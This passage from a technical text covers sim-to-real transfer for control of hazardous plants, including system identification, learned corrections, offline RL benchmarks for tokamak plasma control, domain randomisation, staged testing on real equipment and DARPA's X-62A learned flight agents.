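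(m·g·l·sin φ + C·u)/I

where m is the mass, g is gravity, l is the length, φ is the angle from upright, C is the motor's strength, u is the command and I is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard the pendulum is to turn. Doubling m, C and I together doubles both the top and the bottom, so the acceleration stays the same at every angle and for every command. Recordings of the motion can reveal the ratios m·g·l/I and C/I, but not m, C and I separately.

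The ambiguity does no harm for this pendulum, because any values with the right ratios predict the right motion. It matters if someone hangs an extra kilogram on the end, because the added weight has too little effect in the model with doubled values. Adding a known weight can therefore resolve the ambiguity.

The records of the old controller, u = −0.10x, have a more dangerous ambiguity. If the plant multiplies deviations by an unknown a and the actuator has an unknown strength θ, the designer can estimate only a − 0.10θ from the records. The (a, θ) pairs (1.05, 1) and (1.00, 0.5) both give 0.95. A new policy changes the relation between x and u, so the two pairs then give different predictions of the plant's behavior, which the designer needs to predict correctly.

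Two parameters may also be separable in principle but have such similar effects that noise hides the difference. In that case, more data or a better experiment does help.

### The cost of informative data

To separate a from θ, an engineer can add a small random test signal to the old controller's commands. The plant then experiences different commands at the same deviation. If the noise at each step has a standard deviation s, the test signal has a typical size r and the experiment lasts N steps, the uncertainty in θ is about

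s/(r·√N)

For s = 0.02, the table below shows what is required to estimate θ to within 0.05 and how much the test disturbs the plant.

| Size of test signal | Steps needed | Typical deviation of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| None | No number is enough | 0.064 |
| 0.01 | 1,600 | 0.072 |
| 0.02 | 400 | 0.091 |
| 0.05 | 64 | 0.17 |

Testing with the smallest signal increases the typical deviation by only 12%, but takes 25 times as long as testing with the largest. A test of 1,600 steps takes under two seconds for a controller that acts 1,000 times a second, but more than a day for one that acts once a minute, and the plant may change during that time.

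Small signals near the target show only how the plant behaves there, even if engineers collect data for a long time. Responsible operators often avoid the states where an accurate model is most needed. For example, if a side reaction begins at high temperature, an engineer has to approach that temperature to measure it.

Records of normal operation reflect this caution. *Deep Learning Models for ADITYA-U MHD Equilibrium* (2026) describes a network that predicts the coil currents an Indian tokamak needs for a given plasma. The network did poorly for the divertor coils, which direct the exhaust, because only a small fraction of the records had current in those coils, and the currents were small. For the other coils, it learned the combinations that operators tended to use. Such a network can make accurate predictions on similar records without showing what would happen under an unusual combination.

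Testing a component by itself, as Kovalev and colleagues did with the motor, avoids some of the danger. Engineers can test a pump or a valve on a bench, where a large command cannot overheat a reactor. But bench tests leave out the component's interactions with the rest of the plant, and a plasma has no component that engineers could remove and test.

### Learned actuators and learned corrections

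Engineers sometimes replace only the least accurate part of a simulator with a neural network. This is often the actuator model, because an actuator's electronics and friction are hard to describe with equations. The network learns from recordings of commands and the resulting torque, while ordinary physics equations simulate the rest of the machine. Kovalev and colleagues point out that this method usually requires torque sensors, which are expensive and noisy.

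A residual model keeps the whole simulator and adds a learned correction:

next state = simulator's prediction + r(state, command)

The correction r only has to account for the physics model's errors, so it typically needs less data than a model learned from scratch.

He and colleagues combined a learned component with system identification for a robot arm that strikes blocks. They first trained a network on 100,000 simulated collisions with varying friction and damping. They then kept the network fixed and estimated the friction and damping from as few as ten real collisions. Finally, they made around ten small updates to the network to reduce the remaining error. Longer training on so few collisions would have fitted their noise. In repeated pushing tasks on the real arm, policies trained with this simulator succeeded twice as often.

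Treven and colleagues fit the physics and the correction together. Their method starts with a range of plausible simulator parameters and adds a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, to represent whatever the simulator omits. The designer sets the expected size of the omission and how smoothly it varies. On recordings from a remote-controlled car, the method predicted the motion well from little data, and the best alternative needed more data to match it. The method also learned to park the car by drifting, using substantially less data than the methods compared with it.

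In three of four simulated tests, a version that varied only the simulator's parameters did as well as one with the explicit correction, apparently because the parameters could imitate the missing effects. In the pendulum test, varying the parameters could not reproduce those effects. The hardware evidence for learned corrections comes from the car and the robot arm, where a bad prediction does little damage.

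A correction fitted in one operating regime can make predictions worse in another. Suppose a simulated vehicle has no air resistance, while the real drag is 0.1v² at speed v. An engineer has data only for speeds between 4 and 6 and fits a straight line:

drag ≈ v − 2.5

Over that range, the line is within 0.1 of the true drag. At a speed of 20 it gives 17.5 when the true drag is 40, which is still better than no correction. But at a speed of 1 it gives −1.5 when the true drag is 0.1, so the corrected simulator is much worse there than the original. Below a speed of 2.5, the simulated drag is negative, so it pushes the vehicle forward without using fuel. If the reward is for saving fuel, the controller will probably learn to exploit this.

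The Gaussian process that Treven and colleagues use fails more gracefully. Far from the data, its correction fades to zero and its stated uncertainty rises to the level the designer set. The prediction then depends on the simulator again, and its error bar is only as good as the designer's guess. To limit the damage, He and colleagues instead use their network only when two objects collide and leave all other motion to the simulator's physics.

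Moving a fitted model to another machine is a more extreme change of regime. *The Fusion Equilibrium Challenge* (2026) reports a pilot test of a model that maps coil currents to an image of the plasma's magnetic field. It scored 0.83 for similarity to the correct image on DIII-D, but 0.10 on MAST, a British tokamak, without retraining. Transfer between machines sometimes works. *Uncertainty Guided Online Ensemble for Non-stationary Data Streams in Fusion Science* (Rajput, Schram and colleagues, 2025) cites a network trained to predict disruptions on one tokamak that worked on another. It also cites evidence that predictors trained on low-performance plasmas can fail on high-performance ones.

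### When the plant changes after the fit

Rajput and colleagues' own experiment concerns changes within a single machine, DIII-D. Its toroidal field coils, which produce the main magnetic field, bend slightly under load and can bend far enough to cause brief electrical shorts. The team trained a network on 1,477 discharges to predict this bending from nine measurements, including the currents in the coils and the plasma. They then tested it on discharges from a later range of about 10,000 shot numbers.

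The network did almost as well on held-out discharges from the training period as on its training data. On the later discharges, one summary of its error rose from 0.04 to 0.24. Testing on a random split of old records can therefore make a model look reliable when it is about to go out of date. For a plant that drifts, the fresh data in the last step of system identification should come from a later period than the data used to fit the model.

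The team compared this static network with versions that continued to learn after each discharge.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.119 | 22.4% |
| Updated after each discharge | 0.024 | 4.2% |
| Several updated models, weighted by confidence | 0.022 | 3.8% |

Continual updating cut the mean absolute error by 80%. The best single model learned from the latest five discharges at a time, about an hour of operation. The weighted version combined models that learned from as few as one recent discharge or as many as 200, because the machine wears gradually but maintenance can change it overnight.

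The static network's uncertainty estimates also became less accurate. They were off by about 3% on average in the training period and 22% later, mostly because they were too low. The estimates rose as the machine drifted, which would have given an operator some warning, but they did not rise enough. The updated network's estimates were off by about 7%.

The 80% figure compares updating after every discharge with never updating. Retraining once a month might have captured part of the benefit, but the experiment does not show how much. The network only predicts bending and does not control anything, and the team had not yet used it during live operation. A policy trained on an old model would still need retraining after the model changed.

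Automatic updating risks teaching the model a fault as if it were normal behaviour. Rajput and colleagues removed discharges in which a bending sensor was stuck close to zero. A live system would have to detect such readings itself, or its predictions would gradually come to match the broken sensor's readings.

### Scoring a new policy from old records

Operators want to know how well a new policy will perform before they run it, using only records of past operation. This is difficult because the records show what happened after past commands, and the new policy will give different ones.

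Reweighting the records works if the old controller chose its commands partly at random. The engineer gives more weight to episodes that the new policy is more likely than the old controller to produce. For each step, the engineer divides the new policy's probability of giving the recorded command by the old controller's, then multiplies these ratios together to get the episode's weight. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 180 steps, the weight is about 28 million, so one such episode can determine the whole estimate. Most industrial controllers do not choose at random, so their records may contain none of the commands the new policy would give, leaving nothing to reweight.

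Another approach is to learn a model of the plant from the records and run the new policy on that model. Bao, Sonker and colleagues (2026) built the RL4F benchmark this way in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*. They trained 25 neural networks on about 18,000 DIII-D discharges from nearly a decade. Each network predicts the plasma's state 20 milliseconds ahead and estimates the uncertainty of its prediction. Disagreement between the networks suggests a lack of data.

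The four tasks are to control how the plasma's rotation, density, temperature or pressure varies from its centre to its edge, using heating beams, microwaves and gas. A later news report, 新浪科技's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (2026), gives the number of tasks as six and adds that the NeurIPS 2026 conference has accepted the work.

To create training data, Bao and colleagues started the networks in recorded states, replayed the recorded settings of the beams and gas valves, and saved the predicted plasma states instead of the measured ones. This produced 5,882 artificial discharges with 945,828 time steps. They trained policies with twelve learning methods on most of this data, then tested each policy on the original 25 networks, using targets from 300 discharges kept out of training.

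The same networks thus generated the training data and scored the policies, so the scores don't reflect any gap between simulation and reality. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this in a caption. The small statistical errors they report reflect variation between discharges and random seeds, and would be just as small if all 25 networks were seriously wrong about DIII-D in the same way.

The set-up may also favour methods that learn their own model of the plasma. These methods had the lowest error on every task, but their models had the same design as the networks that produced the data, so they could imitate the test environment more closely than they could imitate a real tokamak. The artificial discharges also cover only the steady middle part of each experiment, and the researchers removed outliers from them, so the scores are probably a poor guide to how a policy would behave as a plasma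 started to fail.

Bao and colleagues compared offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed records, with imitation of past commands. For rotation, two of the reinforcement learning methods had average errors of 24.4 and 26.9, compared with 17.8 for imitation and 8.0 for the best method. These results contradict their statement that offline reinforcement learning had much lower errors than imitation on all tasks.

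The rankings are also unstable. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues, 2026) tested many of the same methods on rotation, again using 25 networks trained on about 18,000 DIII-D discharges. The two papers share several authors.

| Method | Rank in RL4F (of 12) | Rank in Sonker and colleagues' test (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | 1 | 5 |
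| MOPO | 3 | 12 |
| PPO | 4 | 1 |
| Imitation | 10 | 4 |
| MOBILE | 12 | 3 |

(Rotation task only, ranked by average error.)

Sonker and colleagues used real records and scored the methods on three similar discharges, whereas RL4F used artificial records and 300 discharges. These differences could explain the reversals, but an engineer choosing a policy for the real machine would not know which ranking to believe. MOPO, for example, penalises a policy for entering states where the model is uncertain. Bao and colleagues credit such penalties for MOPO's good results, while Sonker and colleagues blame conservative penalties for overly cautious behaviour in their test.

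Sonker and colleagues chose PPO, which had no such penalty, ran the policy on DIII-D, and described the results as promising. Bao and colleagues make a stronger claim, citing that work as verification that policies trained on these networks are effective.

Neither ranking covers a difference in the data available on the tokamak. The networks had learned from careful reconstructions of the plasma, which are not available in real time, so on the machine the policy received faster, rougher estimates from another neural network. Sonker and colleagues had tried to train their plasma model on those estimates but found them too noisy, so they instead added random noise to the policy's readings during training.

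## Training a controller for a range of possible plants

Even careful measurement usually leaves a range of plants that fit the data, and the real plant may drift after the measurements end. A designer can allow for this by training one policy on many simulators instead of only the most likely one. This method is called domain randomisation, and the TCV team applied it to plasma pressure and resistance. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues used it to train a robot arm to push an object to a target in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017). The policy trained only in simulation, but it performed about as well on the real arm.

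### Averages, worst cases and policies that adapt

Let ξ stand for a simulator's adjustable settings, such as mass and friction, and J_ξ(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under those settings. The designer chooses a probability distribution p over the settings. Domain randomisation then looks for the policy with the best average:

maximise over π: the average of J_ξ(π), with ξ drawn from p

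At the start of each episode, the computer draws new settings from p. The rest of the loop is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Robust training looks for the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over π: the lowest J_ξ(π) for any ξ in a chosen set

The designer no longer needs probabilities, only a set of settings that the policy must handle. In each round, the computer finds the settings in the set where the current policy does worst, then updates the policy on those. This search takes a lot of computation, so adversarial training uses a second network to do it. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes a version called robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which one network learns the task while another learns to disturb it.

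An adaptive policy usually keeps the average as its objective but also receives its own recent readings and commands, so it can infer which plant it is running on. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, contrast this with a "conservative" policy, which receives only the latest reading. It cannot tell one plant from another, so it does best with small actions from which it can recover. Adaptation can be implicit, through a recurrent network, or explicit, through a second network that estimates the simulator's settings from the history. In another design, a probing policy first moves the machine briefly to see how it responds. On hazardous equipment, probing carries the same risk as the test signals used in system identification.

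A controller can adapt to the simulator's settings only if they stay fixed long enough for it to infer them, but some designers deliberately change them faster. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports much better results from redrawing a walking robot's friction and mass about every half-second than once per episode. The simulator's friction model was too simple for the real joints, and the frequent changes kept the policy from relying on any one version of it. A policy trained this way has little time to infer the current friction, so it probably becomes more cautious instead of more adaptive.

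### The omitted lag, with randomisation

The small control system from earlier shows what randomisation can miss. Its simulator models the plant as 100/(s+1), but the real plant has two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each and becomes unstable when the loop gain exceeds about 84.

Suppose the designer is unsure of the plant's strength and draws it from the range 50 to 150 instead of fixing it at 100. Each of these simulated plants is stable at every positive gain, so no training episode contains a growing oscillation. With the earlier reward, which subtracts the squares of the output and the command, the best loop gain was 99 at a fixed strength of 100, and it is still 99 when the strength is randomised. A policy trained on this threefold range of plants still makes the real plant unstable.

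Now suppose the simulator includes the two lags and the designer draws their length, τ seconds each, from 0 to 0.05. The Routh test gives the limit on the loop gain as

k < 4 + 2/τ + 2τ

The highest stable gain is 84 for lags of 0.025 seconds and 44 for lags of 0.05 seconds. A gain of 40 is therefore stable in every training simulator and on the real plant, but it is less accurate than a gain of 100. A proportional controller with gain k settles short of its target by a fraction 1/(1+k), which is about 1% at a gain of 100 and 2.4% at a gain of 40. An integral term could remove this error, although the lags would also limit how strong it could be.

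Training would produce a gain well below 44, because near the limit the output swings for a long time before settling. The table gives the best proportional controller for each kind of training under the same reward.

| What varies in training | Best loop gain | Steady error in the simulator | On the real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 | 1.0% | Unstable |
| Strength, 50 to 150 | 99 | 1.0% | Unstable |
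| Lags, 0 to 0.01 s, best average | 56 | 1.8% | Stable |
| Lags, 0 to 0.05 s, best average | 20 | 4.8% | Stable |
| Lags, 0 to 0.05 s, best worst case | 13 | 7.1% | Stable |

A designer who knew the real lags exactly would choose a gain of 24. Compared with that gain, the average policy raises the cost on the real plant by about 1%, and the worst-case policy raises it by 14%. The worst-case policy does worse because it is designed for the longest lags, which this plant does not have.

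Training on lags from 0 to 0.01 seconds produces a policy that works, even though the real lag is outside that range. Even short lags make high gains a worse choice, so including lag in the simulation helped although its size was wrong. This was partly luck, because without a penalty on large commands, the best gain for the same range would be about 100, which is unstable on the plant.

A policy with memory could do better by starting with a low gain and raising it if the plant proved to respond quickly. But what it infers about the plant depends on what varied in training. Suppose it trains on plants that differ only in strength. The real plant's lags make the output slow to respond, so it looks most like a weak plant from training. A weak plant needs a larger command, so the policy could raise its gain when it needs to lower it.

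Randomisation protects only against variation that someone thought to represent. Goel and colleagues say that such methods often rest on strong assumptions about how the real environment will differ. Varying a parameter that resembles a missing effect may not reproduce that effect. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a robot's motors weaken as its battery voltage drops, and that the drop depends on the current load and the battery's temperature and age. If a designer only randomised motor strength from one episode to the next, the policy would never be trained on a motor that weakens just when the most power is needed.

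*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) reports a partly similar result for a four-legged robot. The researchers lowered the position gain from the 220 used in earlier work to 160, because the higher gain could make the real robot unstable. They trained three policies for each of several set-ups and tested them in simulation. Randomisation mostly failed to make the policies more robust, even to changes in the quantities that had been randomised. Latency, the delay between sensing and acting, was the exception. With so few policies the result is suggestive at best, but it fits the example, in which varying the delay matters but varying the strength does not.

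### Random forces in place of missing physics

A designer might hope to avoid listing what is missing by disturbing the simulated plant at random, so that the policy learns to cope with anything. Valassakis and colleagues' experiments give this idea some support. They tested several methods on a real robot arm that had to reach for a point, push a puck and slide it. One method, random force injection, kept the simulator's parameters fixed and added a random force to the equations of motion at every time step:

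mass × acceleration = modelled forces + random force

Applying random forces in the simulator did as well as randomising its parameters or using an adaptive policy, and was much easier to set up. The team had to choose 7 to 13 ranges for the random forces, compared with 31 to 67 simulator parameters for full randomisation. They allowed each method at most two rounds of adjustment after tests on the real arm. A more complicated method might have done better with more tuning, but an engineer may not be able to run even two rounds of tests on a hazardous plant.

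Random forces in the simulator train the policy in states it would otherwise never encounter during training. This helps it handle gusts, bumps and irregular friction, which push a machine around much as a random force does, but it does not help with the omitted lags. If the designer adds random pushes to the simulator 100/(s+1), the best gain stays at 99 however large the pushes are. This is a standard result for linear plants with this kind of reward.

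Suppose the controller is trained against an adversary that pushes on the plant through the same input, and the adversary's score is the controller's cost minus twice the square of its push. The best gain against this adversary is about 139, even further above the real plant's limit of 84. In a simulator without lags, a faster correction is always a good response to a push, so training against more pushes never makes the policy correct more slowly.

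The error caused by a lag, unlike a push, depends on the controller's own command. An adversary could imitate a lag by cancelling each command at first and letting it through later, but it would have to see the commands and be as strong as the actuator. Control engineers do something similar to allow for unknown fast dynamics: they assume a disturbance that can grow with the command, especially when the command changes quickly, and design a controller that tolerates it. In the lag example, this can produce a safe gain without anyone identifying the valve or heater responsible. The engineers still have to decide how large the disturbance can be for each speed of command change, which requires at least a rough idea of how quickly the actuator responds.

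Valassakis and colleagues also tested a version with sensor noise and random delays in the readings. In the lag example, either addition would lower the best gain, noise because a high gain amplifies it and delay because it resembles the missing lags. The noise and delays in that version would probably have protected the plant, but random forces alone do nothing to protect it.

### How wide to make the ranges

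Designers often choose ranges by hand. Valassakis and colleagues began with guesses based on typical values for different materials. They ran a fixed sequence of actions several times on the real arm and in randomised simulators, and adjusted the ranges until the simulated movements varied about as much as the real ones. Finally, they trained policies, tested them on the arm and adjusted the ranges again. On a hazardous plant, records of the old controller could replace the fixed sequence, but the last step would still require running the new policy on the real plant.

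The chance that at least one range misses the true value grows with the number of parameters. If each of 50 ranges independently has a 99% chance of containing its parameter's true value, the chance that all of them do is about 61%. Wider ranges raise that chance but force the policy to handle more plants that do not exist.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give an example that shows the danger on one side. Their plant is

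next x = 1.05x + u + noise

and a squared command costs 1,000 times as much as a squared deviation. Suppose limited data leads the designer to estimate the multiplier as 1.01 instead of 1.05. The best controller for 1.01 subtracts 0.0424x, so on the real plant each deviation grows by a factor of 1.0076 per step. The loop is unstable because of an error of 4% in one number. A controller that has to work across a range containing 1.05 avoids this.

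The same example shows how much performance a controller loses when it is designed for too wide a range. On the real plant, a controller designed for a multiplier of 1.10 has a cost function value about 29% higher than the best controller for 1.05. If the range extends to 1.8, the controller must subtract more than 0.8x to be stable throughout, which makes the value at least six times that of the best controller. Extreme caution therefore degrades performance severely, although the loss from modest caution is small compared with the loss from instability.

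Fujinami and colleagues compared three ways of using experimental data to train a controller: trusting the best estimate of the plant, averaging over a range of plants around that estimate, and preparing for the worst case in that range. They define the worst case as the plant where the controller falls furthest short of the best controller for that plant. This keeps training from concentrating on plants that are difficult for every controller.

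With enough data, the excess cost of all three methods falls in proportion to 1/N. Domain randomisation matches the best possible rate, up to a constant factor, if its range shrinks as the data improves. The bound for robust training is larger, though Fujinami and colleagues have not proved that it must be. In 500 repetitions on a simulated three-variable plant, randomisation and robust training both stabilised the plant with fewer experiments than trusting the estimate did. The researchers could not prove this early advantage for randomisation, and their formal guarantee requires more data for randomisation than for trusting the estimate. They also assume that the plant is linear and belongs to the simulator family, and leave open the effect of using the wrong family.

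### Fitting the ranges to past records

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a way to choose the distribution from records that already exist. For each candidate distribution p, the computer takes every recorded step and calculates the probability that a simulator drawn from p would produce the recorded next state. It then chooses the p that makes the whole record most likely:

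maximise over p: the sum, over recorded steps, of log(average probability of the recorded next state)

As the data grows, this distribution converges to the plant's true settings and its spread shrinks to zero if three conditions hold. The simulator family must contain the plant, the recorded transitions must not be too improbable under any candidate, and the records must distinguish the true settings from all others. When these conditions hold, the result is reassuring, but it concerns the fitted distribution and does not by itself show how well a policy will perform.

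The records of a single old controller often fail the last condition. In the earlier example, such records determine only a − 0.10θ, where a is the plant's multiplier and θ the actuator's strength. Fickinger and colleagues prove that in such cases the method approaches a set of equally good answers and may not settle on the true one. Here the set includes certainty in the true pair (a, θ) = (1.05, 1), certainty in the wrong pair (1.00, 0.5), and distributions spread along the line between them. All of them have the same likelihood, so a program could return a very narrow distribution around the wrong plant. A cautious designer would look for the widest distribution that fits equally well.

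When the family does not contain the plant, the method still converges, but to the best-fitting distribution in the family. If every simulator in the family lacks the lags, that distribution lacks them too, no matter how many records the engineer has.

### What can be proved about an unknown plant

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* gives bounds that require no data from the plant. In the simplest case, the designer has M simulators, one of which matches the plant exactly, and draws them with equal probability. Training finds the policy with memory that has the best average return across the simulators. The bounds limit how far this policy's return over H steps can fall below that of the best policy for the real plant.

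If every pair of simulators differs clearly somewhere, the shortfall grows only as the cube of the logarithm of H. Without that condition, it grows roughly as the square root of H. The total reward can grow in proportion to H, so the shortfall per step becomes small in a long episode. A policy with memory can achieve this because it can use its early steps to identify the plant and then act accordingly.

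One step in the proof also shows that a small average shortfall can include a large shortfall on one simulator. Suppose some policy falls short by at most C on every simulator. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average shortfall is also at most C. No shortfall can be negative, so the shortfall on any one simulator could be as large as the total across all M simulators, which is at most M × C. With 1,000 simulators and an average shortfall of 0.1, the shortfall on the real plant could be as large as 100.

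For continuous ranges, the bound divides by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the plant. If ten independent settings each have a one-in-ten chance of being close enough, that probability is one in ten billion, and the bound would be almost uninformative about a real machine.

The bounds also assume that the policy can get from any state to any other within a limited average number of steps, which is a more serious limitation for hazardous equipment. The paper proves that this assumption is necessary with an example in which the policy must start by choosing one of M actions. One action leads to a state that gives a reward forever, and the others lead to states that never give one. The good action differs from one simulator to the next, and the policy has no information about which simulator it is in before it chooses. With ten simulators, it fails nine times out of ten, even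 though the real plant is in the set and the training was perfect.

A plant cannot recover from a ruptured vessel. A tokamak can usually run again after a disruption, but not within the same discharge. The theorem therefore applies to a robot that can drop an object and pick it up again, but not to most of the failures that worry operators of hazardous plants. Where such failures are possible, the policy has to be safe while it is still identifying which plant it is controlling.

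### Measuring the plant or widening the range

Runs on real equipment are scarce, so an engineer has to decide how much effort to put into measuring the plant. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested this choice on a pendulum. The "real" pendulum was a second simulator with a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5. The training program did not have these values and started with a guess of 1.0 for both.

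The researchers used between 0 and 50 runs on this stand-in to estimate the two numbers, applying random torques and adding noise to the speed readings. They then trained policies either on the estimate alone or on a band extending up to 50% on each side of it. They tested five numbers of runs and five band widths, repeating each combination ten times, for a total of 250 training runs. Returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

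| Training settings | Average return |
|---|---|
| Initial guess | −771 |
| Full plausible range (0.3 to 3.0 for both), no measurement | −749 |
| Estimate from 5 runs | about −420 |
| Estimate from 10 runs | −344 |
| Estimate from 50 runs | −337 |

Ten measurement runs raised the return by 427 points (95% confidence interval 407 to 448). Training on the full plausible range gave no clear improvement over the initial guess, even though that range contained the true values. Randomising around the estimate made the policy worse once any measurements were available. A 20% band lowered the return by 18 to 35 points, and the widest band lowered it by 165 to 198.

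The estimates were still fairly inaccurate after 50 runs. Their average distance from the true values was 0.64, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess. Rizvi and Tomar attribute the remaining error to sensor noise, which biases the fit, and to the grid of values they searched. The policies did well anyway, perhaps because errors in mass and length partly offset each other.

These conditions favour measurement because the simulator had exactly the right equations and only two unknown numbers, which left no missing physics for randomisation to cover. Wide ranges may also need longer training than the fixed 75,000 steps, and the paper does not mention giving the policies any memory, which they would need to adapt to the plant. When the researchers moved the true values further from the initial guess, randomisation did help a policy trained without measurements. They conclude only that engineers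 should first measure the parameters they can identify, then use randomisation for the remaining uncertainty.

That advice seems sound for a hazardous plant too, but the study treats every measurement run as equally burdensome, and its runs applied random torques up to the motor's limit. A reactor's operator would allow only small test signals, which would leave more uncertainty for training to cover.

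### Rare failures behind a good average

Suppose a designer compares two policies on 1,000 simulated plants. The bold policy scores 100 on 999 of them but wrecks the other one, scoring −1,000. The cautious policy scores 97 on all of them. Domain randomisation would select the bold policy because its average is higher, 98.9 against 97.

The designer could prevent this by increasing the penalty for a wreck. In this example, the cautious policy has the higher average return once the penalty exceeds 2,900. Choosing by average return can therefore be safe only if the penalty is large enough given the probability of failure, and the designer may not know either number well.

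Training averages a policy's results over many simulators, but the real plant is a single machine with its own settings. The bold policy fails on one simulator in 1,000, and if the plant's settings match that simulator's, the policy may wreck the plant on the first run.

Training can miss a rare failure. If the computer draws only 500 plants, there is a 61% chance that none is of a kind that occurs once in 1,000 draws. A short episode can also hide a slow failure. At a loop gain of 100, the swings on the lagged plant grow only about fourfold in one second, so an unstable policy could lose little reward in that time.

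A training algorithm may ignore the plants on which the controller fails. In Fujinami and colleagues' method, the computer updates the controller using only the sampled plants that the current controller stabilises, because the long-run cost on the others is infinite. An engineer using the method would need to check the excluded plants separately. The method worked in their simulations, but they have no proof that it converges.

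Risk-sensitive objectives give bad outcomes more weight. A common one is conditional value at risk, the average return over a chosen share of cases with the lowest returns, such as the worst 1%. In the comparison above, the worst 1% is ten plants. The bold policy scores 100 on nine of them and −1,000 on the other, an average of −10, while the cautious policy still averages 97. Training on this objective therefore selects the cautious policy even with the original penalty. The designer sets the level of caution by choosing the share, from 100%, which gives ordinary domain randomisation, to near zero, which approaches worst-case training.

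In the simplest training loop, the computer runs the policy on a batch of simulated plants and updates it using only the episodes with the lowest returns. If it uses the worst 1%, a batch of 1,000 episodes leaves ten for the update. The updates are noisy unless the computer runs many more simulations, and a failure that occurs once in 100,000 episodes will usually be missing from a batch of that size.

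A risk-sensitive objective also cannot add a failure that the simulators lack. Suppose the designer applies it to the plants that vary only in strength, from 50 to 150. The worst 1% are the weakest plants, and the best policy for them has a loop gain of about 98 at a strength of 100, compared with 99 from ordinary averaging. Both values exceed 84, the loop gain at which the real plant becomes unstable.

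## What tests on the real equipment can and cannot show

If every simulator leaves out the same effect, engineers can find it only by testing on the real equipment. They therefore introduce a new controller in stages. At each stage they replace another simulated part with a real one or let the controller do more, so that a failure does little damage and its cause is easier to find.

| Stage | What is real | Omissions it can expose |
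|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The control program | Coding errors, wrong units, missing limits on commands |
| Hardware in the loop | Also the control computer and its wiring | Slow calculations, reversed signs, delays in the electronics |
| No authority | The plant and its sensors, under the old controller | Sensor offsets, readings outside the training range |
| Limited authority | The plant's response to part of the policy's command | Lags, weak actuators |
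| Full authority at low energy | The whole loop | Trouble at handover, clashes with other control loops |
| Stepwise expansion | The whole loop in harder conditions | Effects that grow with energy or speed |

The early test stages can miss instability, as in the small control system with two omitted lags. Its plant becomes unstable above a loop gain of 84. Suppose the old controller has a gain of 20 and the new policy, trained without the lags, has a gain of 100. The policy passes the software and hardware tests because they still use the simulator as the plant. It also passes the stage in which it proposes commands but doesn't control the real plant. Its proposed commands are five times as large as the old controller's, but nothing oscillates because the old controller still runs the plant.

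The lags show up once the policy has some control over the plant. If the engineers send the plant a mixture of the two commands, the loop gain rises with the policy's share of the mixture.

| Policy's share of the command | Loop gain | Size of each swing compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 7% |
| 37.5% | 50 | 48% |
| 80% | 84 | about 100% |
| 100% | 100 | 123% |

The simulator predicts no swings at any gain, so observing clear swings at a share of 37.5% already shows that the simulator is missing something. A straight line through the first two measurements would put the limit at a gain of 88, which is slightly too high. The trend is a useful warning, but the last steps should be smaller than the line suggests.

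Engineers can instead cap how far the policy's command may depart from the old controller's. The policy then has full control when errors are small, and the old controller dominates when they are large. If lags missing from the simulation make the policy unstable on the real equipment, the output would settle into a steady oscillation whose size depends on the cap. With a tight cap, engineers can see the instability while the oscillation is too small to be dangerous.

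Testing at low energy limits the damage but hides effects that grow with energy. For example, the RL24 controllers on DIII-D were most accurate in unheated plasmas. A lower setting is not always more stable, either. At LaSalle, the power swings began after the pumps had tripped and the power had fallen. A small increase can also make failure much more likely. At the Joint European Torus, a large tokamak in England, raising the plasma current from 3 to 3.5 megaamperes increased the share of plasmas that disrupted from about 20% to about 50% (cited in Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025, *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*).

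### Learned agents in a fighter aircraft

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it to test machine-learning agents in dogfights (air combat within visual range). An agent had already beaten an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator in August 2020, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how teams run software-in-the-loop tests, hardware-in-the-loop tests and further modelling before live flight.

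In December 2022, four organisations flew different agents on the aircraft over several days, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations, which he said were to be expected. DARPA does not list the differences, so outsiders cannot judge whether they would have mattered in harder flying.

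The programme skipped a planned intermediate phase with subscale aircraft, which saved a year or more. It relied instead on a safety pilot in the cockpit who could disengage the agent. This protection weakened as the tests became harder. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the agents flew defensive manoeuvres first and then attacked nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of a piloted F-16 at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, the aircraft were about 1.1 seconds apart, which leaves a pilot little time to recognise and correct a mistake.

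The safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights, according to Kohler. This is good evidence that agents trained largely in simulation can fly a real fighter through demanding manoeuvres. It is weaker evidence about any particular agent, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024).

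As of 2025, VISTA also had no real-world sensors to supply data to its agents and had not faced uncooperative opponents, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*. The Air Force has since started to address the lack of sensors. In April 2026 tests described by Kohler, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept an airborne target. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. A parallel programme tested whether the aircraft could follow an agent's commands without exceeding limits set by the user, ExecutiveGov reports.

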